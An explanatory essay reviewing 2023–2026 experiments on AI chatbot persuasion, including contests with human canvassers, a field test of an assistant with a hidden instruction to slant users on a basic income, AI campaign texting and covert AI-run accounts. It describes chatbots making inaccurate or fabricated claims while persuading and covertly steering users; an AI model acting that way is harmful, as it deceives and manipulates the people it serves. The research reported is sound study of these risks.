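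Personalisation has a small effect, which is perhaps the biggest surprise. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model a participant's starting attitude and the reasons for it, training it on dialogues that came with demographic details, and using a reward model that took all of this into account. None of these added as much as one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told one chatbot not to personalise and to use only arguments with broad appeal, and it persuaded people about as well as the others. But even an unpersonalised chatbot reads Anna's objection that people would stop working, and can reply to it. The experiments show that information collected beforehand adds little to that. They didn't test an assistant that has talked to her every day for a year.

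Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive options would shift attitudes by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

Persuasiveness also varies between models from different companies. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models, on another 6,157 people. The chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the position of 16.7% of people relative to the control group, compared with 14.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 13.6% for Google's Gemini 3 and 10.7% for xAI's Grok 4. The order was the same on immigration, but with much wider margins of error. Lin and colleagues found no significant differences between the models they used in Canada and Poland, so the ranking may not hold in other settings.

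### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. A 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang reached this conclusion, as did another in 2025. But both had to rely on experiments with older models, and they don't show how a current chatbot would compare with a professional persuader.

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested that question in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Human persuaders and AI models were online at the same time, and software randomly matched each listener with one or the other. Listeners were not told which they had. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes. The models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, were all instructed to lead with information.

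The researchers recruited increasingly skilled human persuaders. They started with ordinary people recruited online and the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament organised for the study. They then brought in debaters who had competed at world championships, and who practised on real listeners for about an hour and a half before the contest. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the topics a week in advance. The experts could also win £1,000 bonuses.

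The AI was more persuasive than every human group. Across the first two experiments, its persuasive effect was 13.9 points, 6.0 more than the debaters'. In the canvassers' own experiment, their effect was 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI's. No individual layperson or debater was more persuasive than the AI was on average. After the researchers allowed for chance, persuaders in the same group typically differed by about 0.7 points, so on these figures even an unusually gifted debater would be much less persuasive than the AI.

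In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or sympathetic questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. This is evidence against the objection that the contest favored the AI by making people compete on statistics, which it can produce without looking them up.

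The researchers then coached the debaters with a training tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own past results and see what the AI would have written at the decisive moments. In the same experiment, the researchers also limited some of the AI models to the speed and message length of a human debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
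|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

The coached debaters tied with the restricted AI but lost clearly to the unrestricted one. Coaching may have gained them about two points, though the two debater results come from separate experiments.

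Slowing the AI down was easy, but models are bad at writing to a set length, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the conversations already completed, the next day's target was

(E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the model averaged 60 in the first half of the experiment. Its target for the second half would be (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its overall average down to 51. In practice the models averaged 55 words, close enough for a fair match.

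These results cover typed conversation between strangers, not in-person persuasion such as doorstep canvassing, where people can also see and hear the speaker. The software stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have made them slower than they would be in real life. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than the people they hired, and that a message from a friend or a doctor carries more weight than one from a stranger.

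### Persuading people to give money

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations, which, unlike stated agreement, cost participants money. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, a canvasser, or a chatbot that discussed an unrelated topic. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI compared with them was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

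Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. A few more people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of the difference came from donors giving more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it persuaded people by overwhelming them with facts. But they may have rated it higher partly because they felt persuaded.

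The stakes were tiny, and people part more easily with a bonus they received five minutes ago than with money from their own wallets. Attitudes and actions also do not always change together, as several of the same researchers found in a separate study of petitions. Still, the canvassers were doing familiar work for a cause they knew, and the AI beat them by a wider margin than it had in the argument about policy.

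### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's lead in persuasion to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation (not per word).

One possible explanation for AI's persuasiveness is that it writes faster than people do. A human debater may take a minute and a half to type a paragraph, while a chatbot can deliver almost 300 words at once. The extra words leave room for more claims, about 37 per conversation for an unrestricted AI and 12 for one held to human speed and length. People who encounter more claims change their minds more. If this fully explains the effect, AI has no special skill at argument, and a person who could make 37 relevant claims in 15 minutes would be just as persuasive.

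Several results from the 2026 experiments support it:

- Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of persuaders, human and artificial. The relationship held about equally well among the human groups alone.
- When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the gap between AI and humans shrank to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.
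- Restricting the AI hurt it most where the account predicts. Listeners' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

Similarly, in the earlier British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and that the instructions and training methods that raised persuasiveness mostly raised the number of claims too. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues forbade some chatbots to use facts and evidence, and those chatbots persuaded people much less.

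These experiments do not fully isolate the effect of the claims. The handicapped AI was slower and briefer as well as less informative, so the experiment shows that volume matters but not which aspect of it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but that is a correlation. The prompt that banned facts also banned rationality, critical thinking and alternative explanations, and one referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". A chatbot given that prompt might persuade badly for reasons other than the lack of facts.

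Chen, Kalla and Le used the British team's information prompt word for word and found that it made no overall difference across four models. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but GPT-5 less so. GPT-5 changed the position of 20.4% of people when simply told to persuade and 11.0% with the information prompt. The researchers also had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with attitude change, while heavy use of sources and numbers had none.

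This is a problem for a simple version of the account, but it doesn't refute it. A rating of how prominently a chatbot uses evidence doesn't measure how many claims it makes. Strategies also change with the listener. A chatbot may give many statistics to someone who resists its argument, and suggest a phone call only to someone who already agrees. The safest reading is that chatbots can reliably persuade by supplying a lot of relevant information, and that at least one model family had a more effective method available.

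It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might instead be more likely to include the one argument that matters to Anna, in which case the other 36 have no effect. Or she might not weigh the claims at all, and take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The data fit all three explanations. She is responding to reasons in the first two cases, at least if the claims are true, but to something closer to a trick in the third.

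### Why false claims go unnoticed

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of them accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. With the information prompt, 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In one experiment, the figures for GPT-4.5 were 56% and 70%. The reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

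David Rand, a senior author on both the British and the election studies, suggests in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model pushed to keep producing evidence eventually runs out of good evidence and starts making things up. On this view, the falsehoods are a by-product of quantity and aren't what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates were less accurate than those that argued for the candidates' opponents, but no more persuasive.

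False claims don't seem to make a persuader less effective either. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change. Listeners' suspicions that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relationship to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect detection. People felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

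The experiments didn't establish why, but participants may have had no easy way to spot false claims. If a chatbot wrongly tells Anna that employment fell by 2% in a foreign trial of a basic income, she can't detect the error unless she already knows the figure or looks it up. The chatbot was instructed to favour evidence that would be new to her, and few people stop to look things up during a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's long, instant messages may also leave less opportunity to think of objections than a person's shorter, slower ones.

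### Arguing back less

Another possibility is that people lower their guard because they are talking to a machine. Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung had people discuss matters of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. They told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a fellow participant, but a language model wrote every reply and always argued against the participant's first answer. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something they think can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people described AI as having a fixed position or none at all.

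Zakary Tormala, a psychologist at Stanford, offers a more flattering explanation. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, he describes experiments in which people were more willing to hear the other side from an AI than from a person, because they considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Both explanations could be true, for different people or for the same person on different topics. Either effect would help a chatbot most if it were trying to persuade people covertly.

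The effect that Tomaino describes probably doesn't explain much of why AI beat the debaters, because participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Some will have guessed when a 300-word reply arrived in under a second. But other researchers have found that labelling a political message as AI-generated doesn't change how persuasive it is, so the effect may be limited to live conversation or to low-stakes subjects.

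### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month after the first British experiment. In the American election study, about a third remained after a little over a month. In both cases, more of the effect lasted than skeptics of political persuasion would have predicted. Neither result shows how much remains after that.

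The 2026 experiments have the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026, 2,782 of the listeners rated the same policies again, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with those the listeners had given at the time.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect 5–10 months later (points) | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
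|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

By the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen to about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers hadn't preregistered the follow-up, and many of the original listeners didn't return, though those who had talked to an AI were just as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

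The 1.9 points that remained months later are evidence against an old doubt about these experiments, that participants move the slider only to please the researcher. Someone doing that would have no reason to remember months later which way to move it. The lasting effect also counts against the more hopeful theory that AI persuades by rushing people, so its effect soon fades. Psychologists have long found that people who change their minds without much thought tend to change them back. If AI had persuaded people this way, its effect should have faded faster than that of the slower humans, but it didn't.

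About four and a half months later, people from the fourth experiment received another £1 and the same choice about donating it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

A shift of 1.9 points in someone's view of one policy is small, and far from a change in ideology. Its importance depends on how often such conversations happen and whether their effects add up. If each chat moved Anna another two points and the shifts lasted, a year of chats could change her view substantially. But a second conversation might only restore what had faded since the first, or she might be bored by it. Hackenburg and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as one of the main open questions, and the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues is among the few attempts to answer it.

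## Whether the laboratory effects carry over into everyday life

Anna discussed a basic income with a chatbot because researchers paid her to. Outside a survey, someone who wants to change her mind has to reach her, get her to engage, move her view and make the change last. If the aim is a vote or a donation, she also has to act on her new view. The overall effect is roughly the product of these steps, so even a very persuasive chatbot has little effect if hardly anyone talks to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler division from the political scientist John Zaller, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance.

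Evidence from everyday use is much more limited than evidence from the laboratory. So far it suggests that few people have long political conversations with chatbots unless someone pays them to, and that a passing remark from a chatbot has little effect.

### Eight weeks with a stealth chatbot

The most direct test is the field experiment that Velez and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study offered payment. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and those who already had a favourite chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences.

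The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to one of three arms for eight weeks:

- In the stealth arm, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a basic income.
- In the control arm, 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- In the single-conversation arm, 632 people used the ordinary assistant too, but had one openly persuasive chat about a basic income in the final survey.

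Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The hidden instruction told the model to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. When one came up, the model would explain what a basic income is and add a sentence or two for or against it. If Anna had asked for help with her budget after losing shifts at work, the model would have helped her, then said that a regular payment to everyone is one idea for people in her position. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural, and the software cut closing paragraphs in which the mention sounded forced.

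Even so, the topic seldom arose. The assistant raised a basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth arm's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the participants had encountered it. The researchers then gave all three arms a daily economics story and a set of suggested economic topics to discuss. By the end, 60% of the stealth arm had encountered a basic income. The average was 3.0 conversations for people whose assistant argued in favour and 1.8 for people whose assistant argued against. A basic income was also a comparatively easy subject to bring up, because economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

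After eight weeks, participants in the stealth arm had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the side their assistant argued for (95% confidence interval about zero to 0.069). One overt conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. In the hypothetical vote on a basic income, the overt conversation shifted the vote by 21 points and the stealth assistant shifted it by 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7).

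The rarity of the topic explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth arm raised the share of people who had at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points. For those who actually received the argument, the average effect works out at

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

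In a separate survey experiment, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, had larger effects when they argued openly, shifting views of a basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the stealth message was too brief and came while the user was trying to do something else. The sentences naming a basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

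A pilot from the same project supports this explanation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can have a noticeable effect when it shapes a whole conversation on the subject.

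### What users noticed, and what the experiment leaves open

Some users of the stealth assistant became suspicious. On average, people in the stealth arm agreed more strongly than those in the control arm that the assistant was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. That is equivalent to about one person in eight moving up one point, but the researchers did not count how many users had worked out what was happening. People in the stealth arm also rated the assistant as more biased and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it.

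Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, since a company that slants its chatbot could lose customers. The deterrent looks weak in their own data, because participants in the stealth arm trusted the assistant about as much as those in the control arm did and sent about as many messages. Stated reluctance to use a product in future also doesn't show that users would leave, especially when these users were earning money by staying.

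The experiment is good evidence that a company could not quickly win over a large share of its users on a policy by adding a discreet instruction to its chatbot. An average effect above about 0.07 standard deviations is unlikely under these conditions, which favoured persuasion because few people have fixed opinions about a basic income, the topic fits many everyday conversations, and the payments kept people talking.

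The study is much weaker evidence about repetition. Hearing an argument two or three times in eight weeks is hardly a sustained campaign. The weekly surveys found no sign of a growing effect, but there was little that could have accumulated. The researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows how long that effect lasted.

A company could also use methods that this experiment did not test, such as slanting the model in post-training, steering its web searches towards friendly sources, or favouring one side across dozens of subjects. The study tested one slant on one policy, among people who seldom raised the topic themselves. It therefore provides almost no evidence about ideology, which a model would presumably influence through many answers on many questions, and none about self-understanding, which people may discuss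 with a chatbot far more often than welfare policy.

### From changed views to actions

Even a lasting change of view may not affect what someone does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two studies. Participants talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes, either about one of eight petitions or about something neutral, and could then sign a petition. To count as signing, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition and submit the form.

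The persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second, which used different persuasive strategies. Its effects on donations were smaller. Participants in the first study gave the organisation an extra 8 pence from their bonus, and those in the second were 6.1 percentage points more likely to send their charity earnings to it instead of to another charity.

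The chatbots that changed attitudes most did not tend to get the most signatures. The first study compared 15 versions of the chatbot, combining five models with three types of conversation. Across those versions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, or practically zero. Across eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

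A modest correlation would be easy to miss with only fifteen versions and eight strategies, especially since all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points. Comparing individual strategies is more informative, because the instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of the eight at producing signatures. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies got the most signatures, followed by one that had people plan when and how they would act.

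One reason may be that the two effects occur in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes shifted mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A chatbot could get someone who already wants nuclear disarmament to sign a petition for it without changing their mind. Surveys of attitude change might therefore underestimate the effect of a campaign that uses AI to get its own supporters to vote.

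But these participants, too, were in a paid survey, and signing takes little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to using AI in this way is getting people to engage, and that the choice of technique matters less.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterm elections in the United States gave a first indication of how many people do engage. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used AI to text back and forth with voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who wanted to block data centres that lacked local support and was "personally pretty against AI".

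In most cases, a person writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over only if the voter replies, according to a Republican strategist interviewed in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The model works from material the campaign has approved. Convos, one of the companies selling such systems, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than a hundred in 2026, reaching about half that number by July.

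The best-documented case came before the midterms, in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that spring. A group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The opening message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited questions about Taylor's record. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the group's count of texts and replies, and Deseret News (2026) reports that the conversations took place over less than three weeks. Taylor won easily, so the chatbot probably did not decide the result.

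Other figures come from Vector Political, a texting firm quoted by NPR. Tadepalli takes the results of a campaign from CBS News, and companies gave CMOtech, a marketing news site, the results of a campaign focused on Washington.

| Campaign or company | Number contacted | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 | 0.9% |
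| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
| Washington-focused campaign | About 71,000 texts | About 1,400 | 2% |

Vector Political also told NPR that 5–10% of people respond to its texts, which is hard to reconcile with its own totals. Perhaps it texts the same person several times, which would make the rate per person higher than the rate per text. It estimates that 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more messages. The Washington campaign received 115 donations, or about one for every 600 texts.

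All these numbers come from organisations that ran the campaigns or sold the technology, and none of them measures persuasion. Without a control group, we can't know whether the 115 donors would have given anyway, or whether the Wisconsin voters who replied were already leaning towards Taylor. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that even ordinary campaign texts can raise turnout only a little.

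Disclosure may further reduce replies. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant. An Ohio voter told NPR that political texts, sometimes five a day, left her "super, super annoyed", and that she couldn't tell who was behind them.

### From a million texts to changed minds

No study has measured voters' opinions months after they read a campaign text. The illustrative calculation below combines figures from separate sources to give a rough estimate of the effect's size.

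| Step | Assumption | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Each text reaches a different voter | 1,000,000 |
| Engage | 1% reply, as in Wisconsin | 10,000 |
| Engage at length | 15% of those exchange ten or more texts | 1,500 |
| Move | Support for the campaign's side rises by 13 percentage points | 195 |
| Last | A seventh of the effect remains after 5–10 months | 28 |

In one line:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 × 0.13 × 1/7 ≈ 28 people

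The 13-point figure comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for extending in-state college tuition to illegal immigrants. The last fraction comes from the follow-up to the contest between AI and expert human persuaders. The follow-up measured average ratings, so applying the fraction to a number of people requires a further assumption.

The calculation also assumes that a text conversation persuades as well as a paid survey chat, that voters who reply are as open-minded as survey participants, and that shorter exchanges persuade nobody. It assumes that each voter has one conversation and that nothing afterwards reinforces or undoes its effect. It also assumes that views of a candidate shift as much as views of a policy, although the election experiments in the United States found much smaller effects for candidates.

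Changing these assumptions makes a large difference. If 5% of voters replied and every reply led to a fully persuasive conversation, about 930 people would still hold the new view months later. If the conversations were only a seventh as persuasive as those in the experiment, the original estimate of 28 would fall to 4. For a campaign that sends its texts in the final week, the relevant figure is the 195 people who have just changed their minds, since the lasting effect hardly matters. That could decide a very close local race, but not many others.

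### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns care more about the cost of persuading each person than about how many people they persuade. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot persuades a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for a conventional video advertisement, but this result depends heavily on two assumptions.

To find the cost of a chatbot conversation, the researchers recruited people in three ways. They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's social networks that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents each to run the model, a conversation cost $3.68. When they offered people $1 to take part, the cost fell to $2.64. On Prolific, a website where people complete surveys for money, it was $2.39. In their survey experiment, the chatbot's effect five weeks later was about 5 percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 20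 conversations. So the most expensive method costs

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

For advertisements, the researchers started with the same 5-point effect, which they had measured for a three-minute video of a teacher. They then allowed for people paying less attention to an advertisement on YouTube than to a video in a paid survey. Twelve academics and campaign professionals estimated how much of the effect would survive. The lowest answer was 1%, and the researchers used it, which gives an effect of 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents per view, the cost is

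$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

But they made no such reduction for the chatbot. They assumed that its effect on people recruited through a social media advertisement would be as large as in the survey, though they acknowledged that this could overstate it. The median expert thought that 14% of the video's effect would carry over, and using that figure instead lowers the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter. The headline comparison is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper. Some of the same researchers later found chatbots clearly more persuasive than a short video, so newer models would improve the chatbot's estimate, but probably not by enough to close a gap that large.

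The estimates of scale are more robust. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the offer of payment and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues think the response might be lower for a campaign, because people are more willing to answer a university. On YouTube alone, a campaign could show an advertisement to 42 million people in a month, and none of them would have to respond.

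### Covert influence operations

Governments and other groups that run covert campaigns can ignore disclosure rules and post wherever people are already talking. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) documented at least 686 AI-run accounts that had made more than 130,000 posts about American elections since March 2024. The accounts posed as conservatives and replied to real users' posts. They campaigned against Democrats in general elections and took sides in Republican primaries.

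Someone can produce many posts cheaply, so a count of them doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The available evidence suggests that their reach is limited. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's 2024 report, its first on covert operations that used its models. OpenAI graded five of the operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above 2. Several operations had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli is equally doubtful about the hundreds of fake accounts that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, found arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China.

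This evidence is biased because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and campaigns that blend in are harder to catch than those whose accounts talk to each other. We also can't infer from five cases in 2024 what operators can do with the models of late 2026. The secret Reddit experiment by researchers in Zurich showed that AI accounts can get attention when they post where people have asked for an argument, though such places are rare.

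### The sceptical case and its weak points

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, has used findings like these to argue that the alarm over AI persuasion is overdone. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that the laboratory effects are real, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part compared with getting someone's attention and, harder still, changing a view they already hold. Simon expects these obstacles to limit harmful and beneficial uses alike. A chatbot that could talk people out of smoking or a conspiracy theory has the same trouble finding an audience as a propagandist's chatbot. In another article, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more about AI slowly eroding trust in institutions, which none of the experiments above measured.

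Tadepalli goes further, arguing that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Study participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source and may not hold their views very strongly, whereas a real canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Tadepalli also cites the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

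The argument about attention is convincing, and the stealth experiment and the texting figures both support it. The argument from the midterms is much weaker. It relies on advertisements made with AI, but the experiments that alarmed people tested conversations. If the advertisements won anyone over before the last polls, those polls would already include them, so comparing the polls with the result would miss that effect. And when polls miss by four points for other reasons, they can't show whether AI moved the vote by one point.

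Small effects are hard to detect even with a randomized experiment. Suppose researchers randomly chose which voters a campaign would text, and later asked equal numbers of texted and untexted voters how they had voted. In an evenly divided electorate, they would need about 78,000 answers in total for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. The million-text calculation implies an average effect of about 0.02 points across everyone texted. With an effect that small, one would expect to see no change in an election whether or not the chatbots persuaded the few people who talked to them.

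Most campaigns in 2026 were using AI texting for the first time. Some companies told NPR that their clients preferred not to be named. Response rates could rise as the systems improve, or fall as voters tire of them, as has happened with many other ways of contacting voters.

The most serious problem for the sceptics is that some chatbots already have people's attention. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Another 62% said they would use Google search, where an AI-written summary now often appears above the results. One Californian, faced with 61 candidates for governor, uploaded the ballot to Claude on his own initiative and later called his vote the most informed of his life.

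Conversations about voting are a tiny part of what people do with AI. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of conversations with Claude in the United States in late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ask could be much higher, because each person can have many conversations. If a voter has ten conversations a week and asks about the ballot once in the ten weeks before an election, only 1% of their conversations are about the ballot, but that one could still affect their vote. However, the voters who ask may be the ones who follow politics most closely, as Velez and colleagues point out, and such voters tend to be the hardest to persuade.

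A company that controls a popular assistant, unlike a campaign that buys a list of phone numbers, doesn't need anyone to reply to a stranger. In the stealth experiment, the estimated shift of 1 percentage point in the hypothetical vote was an average over everyone assigned to the slanted assistant, including those who never saw the argument. Among a million users, that would be 10,000 extra supporters, compared with 195 from a million texts. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from a loss of 16,000 to a gain of 37,000, and it comes from people whom the researchers paid to keep chatting. Still, a slanted assistant could have a larger total effect than overt conversations by text, even if its average effect per person is much smaller than that of a single overt conversation.

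A chatbot can persuade only through what it writes, and Velez and colleagues see this as some protection. Auditors could ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers change. That would probably catch a slant introduced just before an election, but it would miss one present since the model's release, because the answers would not change.

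## Harm to the accuracy of beliefs

A chatbot can leave someone with a false belief about a factual question, such as whether people on a basic income stop working. The best evidence comes from experiments with conspiracy theories. In most of them, chatbots moved people towards false beliefs about as easily as away from them. The main exceptions were a chatbot told to use only accurate information and a model that mostly refused to mislead people.

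### Four kinds of harm

Suppose that most people on a basic income do carry on working, but that the evidence comes from only a few trials. A chatbot could harm Anna's beliefs about this in any of four ways:

- She comes to believe something false. The chatbot describes a trial in which employment doubled, and no such trial took place.
- She believes something true for bad reasons. She is right that most people carry on working, but only the invented trial convinced her, and an invented trial with the opposite result would have done so just as well.
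- She becomes too confident. The real trials justify being about 70% sure, and she is now certain.
- She loses the habit or the means of checking. After months of good answers she stops looking figures up, or her search engine starts showing a summary by the same model above its results.

Most of the experiments measure false belief by asking people how likely a false claim is to be true. The same ratings also show when someone becomes nearly certain of a falsehood. To detect overconfidence more generally, researchers would have to compare people's confidence on many questions with how often they are right. The conspiracy experiments did not make this comparison.

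Bad reasons for a belief are harder to detect than a false belief, because the belief itself can look correct. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a peer-reviewed study without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. The study's conclusion may still be true, but anyone who believed it because of the study would be right only by luck.

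### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The experiments that use AI to promote false beliefs rely on a method that researchers developed to reduce them. Psychologists had often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as a sense of control, and expected evidence to make little difference to believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that the evidence had been too general. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered those specific reasons in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

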